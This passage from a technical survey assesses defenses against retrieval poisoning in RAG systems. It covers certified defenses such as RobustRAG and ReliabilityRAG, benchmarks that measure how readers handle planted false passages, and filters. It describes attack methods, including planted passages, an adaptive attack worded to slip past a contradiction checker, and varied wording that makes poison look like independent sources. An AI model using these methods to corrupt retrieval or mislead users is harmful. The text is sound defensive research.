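An end-to-end test covers only the attacks the experimenters tried, and a different attack can overturn the result. The score-gap detector in the previous section, for example, stopped working once the attacker planted five passages per question. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call this a common pitfall in AI security, where stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defenses that had passed their tests. They propose instead to prove for each question that no attack within stated limits can spoil the answer.

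Their attacker controls up to $k'$ of the $k$ retrieved passages, can give them any text and any rank, and knows everything about the system. The attacker cannot change the other passages, although the planted ones push out the $k'$ lowest-ranked. Let $\mathcal{R}'$ be the set of all answers the system could give under any such attack, and let $M$ be 1 if an answer contains the right one, $a$, and 0 otherwise. The score for a question is the worst case:

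$$\tau = \min_{r'\in\mathcal{R}'} M(r',a)$$

*Certified accuracy* is the average of $\tau$ over a set of questions. If it is 38%, the right answer appears in the output on 38% of those questions, whatever the attacker writes. Because $M$ works by string matching, "Dix or Newton" would still count as correct.

### Answering from one passage at a time

In an ordinary system the reader processes all the passages together, so a false passage can change how the reader treats the others, for instance if it contains a claim that the right answer is outdated. RobustRAG, a defense by Xiang and colleagues, prevents this with a strategy called *isolate-then-aggregate*. The reader answers the question from each passage separately, or outputs "I don't know" if the passage does not help, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own answer. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

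For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves five passages for the carol question and every honest one names Dix:

| Planted passages | Votes for Dix | Most votes Newton can get | Is Dix guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | No |

The winner is safe if its lead among the honest answers is greater than $k'$, the number of planted passages. With one planted passage the lead is 4, so the winner is safe. With three the lead is only 2, so the attacker can win the vote.

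Real passages rarely all agree. Suppose one of five passages is planted. Of the four honest ones, two name Dix, one credits Newton by mistake, and one does not answer the question. Dix then leads by only one vote among the honest passages, so a planted vote for Newton produces a tie and the guarantee no longer holds.

Voting does not work directly on free text, because "Dix" and "William Chatterton Dix wrote it" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords, at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The reader then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage. In the experiments a keyword had to appear in three answers or in 20% of them, whichever was fewer. With ten answers, one of them from a planted passage, the threshold is two:

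- If "Dix" appears in six honest answers, it always stays.
- If "Newton" appears in none, the planted passage can raise its count only to one, so it never stays.
- If "Greensleeves" appears in exactly one, the attacker can decide whether it stays.

Xiang and colleagues certify a question by running the final step with every possible combination of the words the attacker controls and keeping the worst result. They count the question as a failure if the attacker controls more than about 15 words.

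Another version adds up the next-word probabilities from the separate passages at each step as the reader model writes its answer. No passage can add more than 1 to any word's total, so the same kind of margin argument applies.

### What the certificate covers

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per dataset, using the top ten Google results and two models with 7 billion parameters. With one of the ten passages corrupted, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a set of news questions. When the models had to write short answers, it was 31% to 38% on RealtimeQA and 26% to 36% on NQ. It fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupted.

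These figures are lower bounds, and a question without a certificate may still be safe. On NQ, the keyword version with Mistral-7B had a certified accuracy of 26%. It scored 64% under the PoisonedRAG attack and 62% under prompt injection, in which the planted passage contains instructions to the reader. Its accuracy against the worst possible attack therefore lies between 26% and 62%, and neither certification nor attack testing can narrow that range alone.

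RobustRAG's proof covers only the questions that pass certification. Computing the certificate requires the clean passages and the right answer, so an operator cannot compute it for a live question. Later papers sometimes describe the guarantee too broadly. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a newer certified defense, summarizes RobustRAG as a proof that "accurate responses are always returned" if the number of malicious documents is bounded.

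### The largest set of documents that agree

RobustRAG's keyword version loses a lot of information, which hurts long answers most. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the separate answers only to choose documents, and then give the reader the chosen documents in full. Their method, published in September 2025, has four steps:

1. The reader answers from each document separately, and the system drops documents that yield "I don't know".
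2. A small model trained to recognize contradictions compares every pair of answers.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If several sets tie, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The reader answers from that set.

If three documents name Dix and two name Newton, the system keeps the three. If it has two of each, it keeps the pair that includes the top-ranked document. This helps when the top-ranked document is not poisoned, but if it is, the attacker decides which pair the system keeps.

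Shen and colleagues argue that search rank is a useful sign of reliability because search engine operators have fought attempts to manipulate it for more than two decades. This is plausible for web search, but it does not apply to a corpus where the retriever ranks by similarity, because attackers often write planted texts to rank first. In the paper's experiments, a reranking model set the order and the experimenters chose where to put the planted document, so the results do not show how hard it is to reach the top rank.

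Their main theorem covers an attacker who controls at most a fifth of the documents. If the contradiction checker's errors are rare enough and independent, the chance that a planted document enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the list grows. With a perfect checker, the method keeps exactly the honest documents as long as they are a majority. For short lists, they simulated a checker that wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between honest and planted documents. In lists of ten, planted documents almost never got through unless there were more than about three.

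The conditions on the checker are hard to meet. For $m$ honest documents, its error rate on honest pairs must be below $1/(2m)$, which is about 6% for eight documents and 1% for forty. A checker with a fixed error rate will fail this condition once the list is long enough. It is also doubtful that the checker's errors are independent, because an answer worded to get past the checker when compared with one "Dix" will probably get past it with the others.

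Finding the largest consistent set among 20 documents means checking about a million subsets, and 50 documents have far too many subsets to check. For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 samples of two documents each, favoring highly ranked documents, and apply the contradiction check to the 20 answers these samples produce. If planted documents have 10% of the total weight, a sample is clean, meaning it contains none of them, with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and at least half the samples are clean with probability of at least 97.9%. But the contradiction step can tolerate nearly half its inputs being bad only if the checker makes no errors.

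The weights also make the guarantee depend heavily on rank. In the experiments, each document had 90% of the weight of the one ranked above it. The bound works only if a sample is more likely than not to be clean. With 50 documents, that condition fails if the top four are planted, but holds even if the bottom 38 all are.

### Accuracy and the adaptive test

The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents. In the attacked conditions, one of the ten contains a planted false claim. Shen and colleagues used 100 questions from RealtimeQA and 500 from NQ.

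| Dataset and system | No attack | False document ranked 1st | False document ranked 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no defense | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RealtimeQA, RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| NQ, no defense | 66.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| NQ, RobustRAG | 60.4% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| NQ, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

When there is no attack, ReliabilityRAG barely lowers the score here, while RobustRAG lowers it by about six points on both datasets. On NQ the attack itself lowers the undefended system's score by roughly the same amount, so the undefended system does at least as well as RobustRAG in every column. An operator who installed RobustRAG for such questions would be giving up those points for protection against worse attacks than this one.

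Shen and colleagues also tested an attack aimed at their contradiction check. The attacker alters a document to push an answer such as "Dix or Newton", which the checker rarely flags as contradicting "Dix". They used Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, with the sampling method and 50 documents, and averaged five runs. Both attacks used prompt injection.

| Rank of planted document | Selected, standard attack | Selected, adaptive attack | Accuracy, standard attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
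|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 72.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| 25 | 12.3% | 12.6% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 71.8% | 71.2% |

At the top rank, the altered document gets through more often, but accuracy does not fall. When "Dix or Newton" appears next to documents that name only Dix, the reader model often answers Dix. The changes that help the document evade the check also make it less harmful, even without the defense. With the planted document at rank 50, an undefended system scored 33.4% under the adaptive attack and 9.2% under the standard one. However, this is only one adaptive attack, written by the defense's designers, and by the standard of a proven bound it cannot establish that a better one would fail.

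The first row also shows that practice can differ greatly from the theorem's assumptions. Only 1 document in 50 was planted, which is well below a fifth, but it entered the final set on 61.4% of questions. Shen and colleagues point out that many of the honest documents are irrelevant and drop out, so a planted document at the top can have much more influence than its nominal weight suggests.

### A bound on movement instead of answers

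Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, bound how far planted passages can move a numerical representation of the retrieved text. PRA-RAG retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It turns each group into a vector and picks the group at the center of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the vectors. The reader then receives a weighted average of that group's embeddings in place of the text. (For models such as GPT-3.5, which accept only text, a second model first turns the average into words.)

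The method needs most groups to be free of poison. With $K$ passages, groups of $n$ and $\varepsilon$ planted passages, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

One planted passage among the eight leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, which is enough for PRA-RAG's guarantee to hold, but two leave only 20. The guarantee therefore covers only one planted passage. A simple vote would cover three if the other five passages all agreed.

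PRA-RAG bounds the angle between the vectors it chooses with and without an attack. Under the PoisonedRAG attack on NQ with Vicuna-7B, the bound averaged 1.74 radians, or about 100 degrees. Vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so an attack could stay within the bound and still replace the original representation with an unrelated one. The proof also does not connect any given angle to a right or wrong answer. Tan and colleagues say in the main text that they do not assume clean and poisoned passages are strictly separable, but their appendix describes a separation between clean and poisoned groups as necessary for selecting a clean one. An attacker who closely imitates honest passages would undermine that condition.

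The attack success rates for PRA-RAG are therefore test results, not proven limits. The paper's headline result is 1% attack success and 71% accuracy on MS-MARCO with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, which means one passage in eight. No single result in its tables combines those two figures. With Vicuna-7B, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 1% of questions and accuracy was 68%, while CorruptRAG succeeded on none and accuracy was 71%.

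A lower attack success rate did not always mean more correct answers. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG cut the attack success rate to 3% but answered only 37% of questions correctly, while 24% of attacks succeeded against RobustRAG, which answered 56% correctly.

### When the assumptions fail

All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of planted passages in the retrieved set, not on the poison budget. A certificate that covers one corrupted passage in ten does not apply to the standard PoisonedRAG test, where planted texts made up nearly all of the retrieved passages.

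The answer must also appear in several of the unpoisoned passages. In Shen and colleagues' Google results, the right answer appeared word for word in an average of 26% of documents for RealtimeQA, 31% for NQ and 19% for TriviaQA, or about two or three documents in a list of ten. If three documents contain the answer Dix and the other unpoisoned ones give no answer, a vote can withstand at most two planted passages. If only one document contains it, a single planted passage can tie the vote.

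This scarcity of documents containing the answer also affects the tests with several planted documents, so Shen and colleagues replaced documents that lacked the answer with paraphrases of ones that had it. On the altered RealtimeQA set, with four of ten documents attacked, ReliabilityRAG scored about 52% and RobustRAG about 26%. Real search results would usually offer less support for the right answer, so both figures are probably optimistic.

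Finally, the question must be answerable from a single passage. For the earlier question about the birthplace of the carol's author, a reader that sees the two necessary passages one at a time could answer "I don't know" each time. RobustRAG would then have no votes to count, and ReliabilityRAG's basic method would drop both documents before looking for contradictions. Xiang and colleagues restricted their study to single-passage questions and suggest splitting harder ones into parts. Putting several passages in each group would help only if the necessary ones were in the same group, and it would leave fewer groups to outvote the attacker.

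### Influence is not survival

Planted text has no influence on a reader that ignores every passage, but neither does correct evidence. ReliabilityRAG's formal definition of robustness has the same gap, because it requires only that the chosen set contain no planted documents, and an empty set qualifies. (Shen and colleagues measure accuracy separately for this reason.)

A vote can also be stable after the correct evidence is lost. Suppose the top four passages give an outdated answer and the fifth gives the current one. If a planted passage displaces the fifth, evidence survival for that question is zero, but the outdated answer still wins by at least four votes to one, regardless of the planted passage's wording. Certified accuracy would count this question as a failure because it checks the answer against the correct one, but a bound on influence alone would make the system look very robust.

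Evidence can also survive without a guaranteed answer. Suppose the top two of ten passages name Dix and the other eight give no answer. Two planted passages can push those two no lower than third and fourth place, so the evidence survives. But the vote may be tied at two each, so Dix is not guaranteed to win.

*With Argus Eyes* (2026), which studies relevant material that retrievers systematically miss, observes that defenses like RobustRAG work on passages the system has already retrieved. They cannot restore evidence the retriever missed. To measure survival in the keyword version of RobustRAG, an experimenter should count the passages that go into the separate calls, because the final prompt contains only keywords.

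### The cost, and the defenders' reply

For ten passages, the keyword version of RobustRAG needs eleven model calls, one for each passage and one to combine the results. Because the separate calls are short, Xiang and colleagues measured response times only 1.16 to 3.65 times those of an ordinary system. ReliabilityRAG also needs up to eleven calls for ten documents, plus as many as 45 comparisons by the contradiction checker, and its sampling version needs about 21 calls. With eight passages, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG in the same tests. With sixteen passages, PRA-RAG took 65 to 72 seconds, or 11 to 13 when it sampled 200 groups instead of trying them all.

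Quality drops most for long answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies without any attack, a judge model gave the undefended system 81.0 out of 100, ReliabilityRAG 80.1 and RobustRAG 61.2.

Xiang and colleagues reply that the added running time is small for a defense with a proof, since well-known certified methods for image classifiers can take over 100 times as long as the undefended model. They also found that RobustRAG held attack success to 15% or less in their tests, including on questions it could not certify. They defend the cap on planted passages by arguing that if malicious passages outnumber useful ones, even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone.

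That last point is correct, but such contexts may still be common, even if no reader could do better with them. A cap of one in ten is reasonable for a search engine that is hard to manipulate, but much less so for a collection that anyone can edit. Xiang and colleagues accept that stronger attackers call for defenses at the retrieval stage, to reduce the number of planted passages before RobustRAG combines the answers. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes such defenses and gives a sufficient condition for one of them, RAGPart, to be robust.

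## Is it enough that correct evidence reaches the model?

If a reader nearly always answers correctly once the correct passage is in its context, a developer can measure evidence survival and stop there. If it often fails even then, the developer has to test the reader too. The number that separates these two views is the rate of *correct answers given survival*. With $H_q$ as before, let $C_q$ be 1 if the system answers question $q$ correctly on the poisoned corpus and 0 otherwise. Then

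$$\text{correct answers given survival} = \frac{\sum_q H_q(D)\,H_q(D\cup A)\,C_q}{\sum_q H_q(D)\,H_q(D\cup A)}$$

On a clean corpus, correct evidence is probably enough for most questions. Banerjee and colleagues found that the top ten chunks from their news collection held at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. Using those chunks, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 60%, 48% and 44% of the 50 pilot questions correctly. Given every relevant article and 20 others, the same models scored 86%, 82% and 78%. The two contexts differ in other ways, so missing evidence may not explain the whole gap. Neither contained planted false articles.

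Another test in the same paper suggests that models use evidence less reliably when it contradicts general knowledge. The context always held two facts that together gave the answer, but when the second fact contradicted general knowledge, accuracy fell from 79% to 72% for GLM-5.2 and from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

### Questions that keep their evidence may be easier

An end-to-end test can make surviving evidence look more useful than it is. Suppose evidence survives on 60 of 100 attacked questions, and the system answers 45 of those correctly but only 10 of the other 40. Survival then seems to raise accuracy by 50 points, from 25% to 75%. But a passage that stays in the top-k during an attack usually ranked near the top before it, perhaps because the question is simple or the subject well known. If the reader model can answer 42 of those 60 questions from training alone, most of the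 gap comes from the questions rather than the evidence. Differences between questions may also help explain Dahal and Xiong's finding that the attacker's answer was more common on questions that had lost all their evidence.

To avoid this problem, the experimenter has to set the context and ask the same question twice. One context holds the poisoned passages and the correct one, and the other holds the same poisoned passages with a neutral passage in place of the correct one. The value of the evidence is the difference in accuracy:

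$$V = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{poison and evidence}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{poison only})$$

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, used a similar control to find out why readers miss a correct passage in their context. They kept the correct passage and replaced its strong competitors with weaker ones, without changing the number or length of passages. Exact-match accuracy rose by 6.0 points for Phi-2 and 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, both very small models. The other passages were real text that nobody had written to deceive, so competition from similar passages can lower accuracy even without an attacker or a longer context.

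### A context with two correct and six poisoned passages

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tests this question most directly. In this attack, one attacker's passages appear to come from several independent sources. Lee and Kim used 2,982 questions from NQ and HotpotQA, each paired with six poisoned passages that support the same wrong answer.

They sort every output into one of four outcomes. For the carol question, these would be:

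- a *correct answer* ("Dix")
- the *attacker's answer* ("Newton")
- an *abstention* ("I don't know")
- a *third answer*, which is neither the right one nor the attacker's ("Charles Wesley")

Each output falls into exactly one category, so the shares add up to 100%. The attack success rate is the share of outputs in the second category.

Each reader answered the questions under three conditions. In the clean condition, it received the top ten passages from a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. In the ordinary attack, the six poisoned passages were added to the retrieved candidates before the top ten were chosen. In the third condition, which Lee and Kim call *forced exposure*, the reader always received six poisoned passages, two that support the right answer and two neutral ones. The table gives the results for one of their two retrieval set-ups, and its last four columns all come from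 forced exposure.

| Reader | Correct, clean | Correct, ordinary attack | Correct, forced | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7% | 34.9% | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.4% | 32.0% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 48.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9% | 32.8% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9% | 27.3% | 13.9% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 21.1% |
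| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6% | 21.4% | 12.3% | 16.1% | 48.3% | 23.3% |

In the forced context, every question has correct evidence, yet the readers answer only 12% to 19% of them correctly. The attacker's answer accounts for less than a quarter of the outputs. Another 60% to 72% are abstentions or answers that are neither correct nor the attacker's.

The readers got fewer than half of the questions right even on the clean corpus, so not all of this failure is due to the attack. The scoring also requires an exact match with a listed form of the answer, and a more lenient rule raised accuracy by 4.6 to 13.4 points. One of the researchers checked 250 third answers from the clean condition by hand and found that about 15% contained the right answer in a form the scoring had missed.

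Lee and Kim therefore also track individual questions across conditions. Of the questions a reader answered correctly on the clean corpus, only 22% to 31% stayed correct in the forced context. For Qwen2.5-72B, 30% stayed correct, 26% changed to the attacker's answer, 31% to an abstention and 12% to a third answer. Question difficulty cannot explain these losses, because the reader had already answered all of these questions correctly.

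The ordinary attack supports the same conclusion under more realistic conditions. At least one correct passage reached the top ten on 90.2% of questions, alongside about four poisoned passages on average. Qwen2.5-72B answered 34.9% of all questions correctly, so its accuracy on questions with a correct passage was at most 39% (34.9/90.2, if all its correct answers came from those questions). If better retrieval supplied a correct passage for the remaining 9.8% of questions, and the model did no better on them than on the others, overall accuracy would rise by less than four points, compared with the almost twelve points lost to the attack.

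The forced test shows that surviving evidence is often not enough, but it has several limits. Lee and Kim fixed the mix of six, two and two in advance, which they say maximises the contest between passages, and tried no other ratio. Nearly two-thirds of the questions come from HotpotQA, where an answer can depend on two particular passages, so two passages that each support the right answer may not always contain all the evidence needed. None of the three conditions keeps the six poisoned passages while removing the two correct ones, so the experiment does not measure $V$, the amount by which the evidence helped.

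### Equal attack success, different failures

In the forced context, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B have nearly the same accuracy, and their attack success rates are 21.2% and 21.0%. But Qwen2.5-72B abstains on 36.0% of questions and gives an answer that is neither correct nor the attacker's on 23.8%, while the figures for GPT-OSS-120B are 19.5% and 41.0%.

This difference matters because users who read "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but a confident wrong name gives them no reason to, even if it is not the name the attacker wanted. The two systems would look equal in a report that gave only accuracy and attack success.

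However, some of the difference is an artefact. GPT-OSS-120B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on 14% to 23% of these questions it reached the output limit first. The scoring counts a truncated output as a third answer, so truncation could account for most or all of the 17-point gap in third answers. Experiments that use the four outcomes should count unfinished outputs separately.

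Errors in the recorded attacker's answer can also inflate the number of third answers. If the planted passages name Wesley but the record says Newton, a reader that follows the passages is counted as giving a third answer. Lee and Kim found that in about a third of an earlier pool of groups, the passages mostly supported a different wrong answer from the recorded one, and they corrected the record. In a later hand check of 100 released groups, 76 met their strict standard of support for the attacker's answer.

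### Copies and varied wording

Lee and Kim also tested whether it matters that the six poisoned passages differ from each other. On 500 questions, they gave Qwen2.5-72B the forced context once with six near-identical passages and once with six that made the same claim in different words:

| Poisoned passages | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
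| Varied | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

Varied wording raised the attack success rate by 18.8 points (95% interval 15.4 to 22.4). One plausible reason is that varied passages look like independent sources that agree.

Accuracy, shown in the first column, was slightly lower with the near-identical passages. That attack failed by the measure of attack success rate, which was only 4.0%, but the reader still gave no correct answer on 83.6% of questions. In this experiment, variety had little effect on how often the surviving evidence led to a correct answer, and mainly changed what the reader output when it didn't answer correctly.

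The result comes from one reader, and other models respond differently to copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models news reports that made false claims about invented people, so the models could not check them against anything learned in training. The reports came from different invented outlets. These are the shares of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true:

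| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro followed Lee and Kim's pattern and accepted more claims from varied reports than from exact copies. Llama 3.2 did the reverse, accepting twice as many claims from exact copies. The difference was not statistically significant for phi4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every single report.

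Information about the source changed some of these results. When a note said that the three identical reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims. The same note lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate to 79% and had no significant effect on the two smaller models. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the claims when the three copies came from three different outlets, but none when they all came from one. Omitting source names from the context therefore removes information that some models would use.

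This test involved judging claims, not retrieval, and no report contradicted the false ones, so it cannot establish how copies fare against correct evidence. It does give a reason to run both versions of a poisoned context on each reader, because the more harmful version varies by reader.

### How many correct passages does it take?

Lee and Kim tested only one ratio. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, varied the number of correct and poisoned passages separately. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which have since been replaced by newer models.

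The study uses three kinds of passage. *Adversarial* passages come from the PoisonedRAG method and support a wrong answer. *Guiding* passages come from the same method but support the right one. *Untouched* passages are the best matches from the original corpus. For each question, the reader chose between the right answer, the attacker's answer and "I don't know". These are the shares of right answers on NQ when the context held one passage or none:

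| Model | No passage | One guiding | One adversarial | One adversarial, sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 98% | 48% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 98% | 33% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 98% | 58% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 95% | 35% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 98% | 49% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 90% | 49% | 87% |

With a guiding passage and nothing to contradict it, every model scored at least 90%, so in this situation getting correct evidence to the model is nearly enough. The last column shows results with a prompt that invited the model to reject a misleading context. This prompt helped the stronger models a great deal but made GPT-3.5 worse. The format makes this defence look easier than it would be in practice, because a model that rejects the passage has only one other answer to choose.

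Su and colleagues then mixed zero to five adversarial passages with zero to five guiding ones. They scored the results with an F1 measure that works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C+2I+A}$$

where $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. An abstention therefore costs half as much as a wrong answer. Scores fell as the number of adversarial passages rose from zero to five, and rose as the number of guiding passages did. Guiding passages helped most when there were many adversarial ones. That is partly because there was more to recover, as the models already did well when the context held few false passages.

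By contrast, adding untouched passages to a context with one adversarial passage barely improved scores, even though the poisoned share of the context shrank. Su and colleagues suspect that the number of adversarial passages matters more than their share. A related explanation is that many untouched passages do not contain the answer, so they do not contradict the false one. For a question about the number of episodes in the fourth season of *Chicago Fire*, the best match in the clean corpus was a note about audience ratings. Adding nine passages like that to one adversarial passage would lower the poisoned share to 10% without adding any correct evidence.

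This affects how to read studies that report only the poisoned share. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), for example, compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on contexts in which none, a third, two-thirds or all of the passages were misleading. Accuracy fell as the share rose, and the differences between the four conditions were statistically significant for both models. But a context that is one-third misleading could contain two correct passages for each misleading one, or no correct passages. Experimenters should also report the number of correct passages.

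A grid like the one Su and colleagues used can also separate the effect of the ratio of correct to poisoned passages from the effect of their number. If only the ratio matters, one correct and one poisoned passage should give the same accuracy as three of each.

### One direct falsehood against many true records

Guiding passages are unusually good evidence, because a model wrote them to state the right answer as plainly as the adversarial passages state the wrong one. Real evidence is often less direct. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this harder case with research agents, which search repeatedly before they answer. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on a given date and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document names the supplier. The agent must combine certificate entries with delivery records, and two separate sets of records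 lead to the same answer. The benchmark then adds one ordinary-looking document that names a different supplier outright.

Each task had one false document and an average of 16 or 17 true records, all of which stayed in the corpus. Accuracy still fell from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models gave the planted answer on 73%, 80% and 98%, respectively, of the tasks each had solved on the clean corpus. Counting passages would have predicted the opposite, so the ratio of true to false passages means little unless the passages on each side state their answers equally directly.

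These failures are not all failures of reading, because a record in the corpus helps only if the agent finds it. *DRNOISE* separates the two causes with

$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

Here $d$ is the chance of giving the planted answer, and $r$ is the chance that the agent finds records that refute it before it stops searching. The chance of giving the planted answer is $\delta_0$ if the agent does not find these records and $\delta_1$ if it does. In the search logs, agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less and see fewer of the records, but some adopted it after the search had returned decisive evidence against it. The benchmark does not estimate how much each kind of failure contributes.

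### When several answers are correct

All the tests so far assume one right answer per question. The earlier question about Michael Jordan's birth year has two, one for the basketball player and one for the professor, so a reader that gives only one of them answers incompletely. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) also labels such questions separately from conflicts caused by misinformation.

Wang and colleagues built a set of 500 such questions, called RAMDocs. Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents. The context also includes up to two documents with a false answer and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. On average, a question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer. An output counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

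Their proposed method, MADAM-RAG, is a debate. A separate copy of the model reads each document and answers from it alone. Another call to the model, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary. The copies then see the summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds or until none of them changes. The aim is for the professor's document to keep its advocate even if several other documents discuss the basketball player. The table compares it with an ordinary prompt that contains all the documents, and with AstuteRAG:

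| Model | No documents | Ordinary prompt | AstuteRAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 20.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 28.0% |

The debate improves on the ordinary prompt by 1.8 to 5.8 points. Even the best system still fails on about two-thirds of the questions, although the context contains evidence for every valid answer. An output with two of three valid answers counts as a failure, the same as one with none. In Korn's comparison, the debate design was far less accurate than the plain one, even on a clean corpus.

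Results on two other datasets show why no single response to conflict works. AstuteRAG beat the ordinary prompt with all three models on FaithEval, where documents conflict but only one answer is right (37.1% against 27.3% for Llama 3.3 70B). It did worse than the ordinary prompt with all three on AmbigDocs, where several answers are valid and there are no planted errors (46.8% against 54.2% for the same model). AstuteRAG chooses the most reliable group of documents, which helps when the others are false but hurts when they are also true.

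Wang and colleagues also varied the balance of the documents in tests with Llama 3.3 70B. In one test, each question had two valid answers and no false documents. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. As the imbalance grew, the ordinary prompt's score fell by up to 8%, which they attribute to the reader favoring the better-supported answer. In another test, each valid answer had one document, and the number of false documents rose from one to three. The scores of the ordinary prompt and AstuteRAG each fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained the highest.

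For questions like these, an experimenter has to count survival separately for each valid answer. If the passage about the professor drops out of the context, a system that gives only the basketball player's birth year gives a correct but incomplete answer, and a test that lists only that year would record a success. The four outcomes also require scoring each answer as present or absent, because an output can contain one valid answer, omit another and include the attacker's.

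### What a survival rate can predict

Survival predicts accuracy best when the surviving passage states the answer plainly and little in the context contradicts it. As poisoned passages come to outnumber correct ones, each surviving correct passage improves accuracy less, and neutral passages do little to offset this. Variety in the poisoned passages can affect whether the reader repeats the attacker's claim, abstains or gives another wrong answer, though the direction of the effect depends on the reader. When a question has several valid answers, a passage that supports one of them cannot make up for the loss of another. An average over all questions whose evidence survived mixes these cases, so the rate of correct answers given survival is more useful when the experimenter breaks it down by the number of correct passages, poisoned passages and valid answers.

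## Do filters and agreement checks keep the correct evidence?

People who build filters expect the reader to return to the correct passage once the false ones are gone. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) share this view in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, where they propose a fast filter called RAGDefender. Critics reply that filters remove correct evidence too. In *SeCon-RAG*, Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that coarse filters throw out useful passages along with harmful ones, especially when there is little poison to find. Minority evidence, like the lone passage about Professor Jordan, seems most at risk.

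### Poison kept and evidence discarded

A filter can make two errors. *Poison kept* is the share of incoming poisoned passages that the filter lets through, and *evidence discarded* is the share of incoming correct passages that it removes.

Suppose a filter receives ten passages for the carol question. Two name Dix, five credit Newton and three only describe the tune. Here are three filters it could be:

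| | Dix passages left | Newton passages left | Tune passages left | Poison kept | Evidence discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2 | 5 | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Mild filter | 2 | 3 | 3 | 60% | 0% |
| Strict filter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 20% | 100% |
| Majority filter | 0 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The strict filter keeps 20% of the poisoned passages, compared with 60% for the mild filter, but it also removes both Dix passages. The attack success rate would probably fall because only one Newton passage is left, but a reader model can no longer answer correctly unless it learned the answer in training. The majority filter keeps the passages that support the most common answer, so here it keeps every Newton passage and removes both Dix passages.

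The experimenter should also count questions, using $H_q$ as before, because discarding a passage matters only if the remaining evidence is incomplete. The experimenter should also run the filter on the clean corpus, where removing correct evidence has no offsetting benefit. The word-overlap filter, for example, halved clean nDCG on NFCorpus.

### TrustRAG, AstuteRAG and InstructRAG

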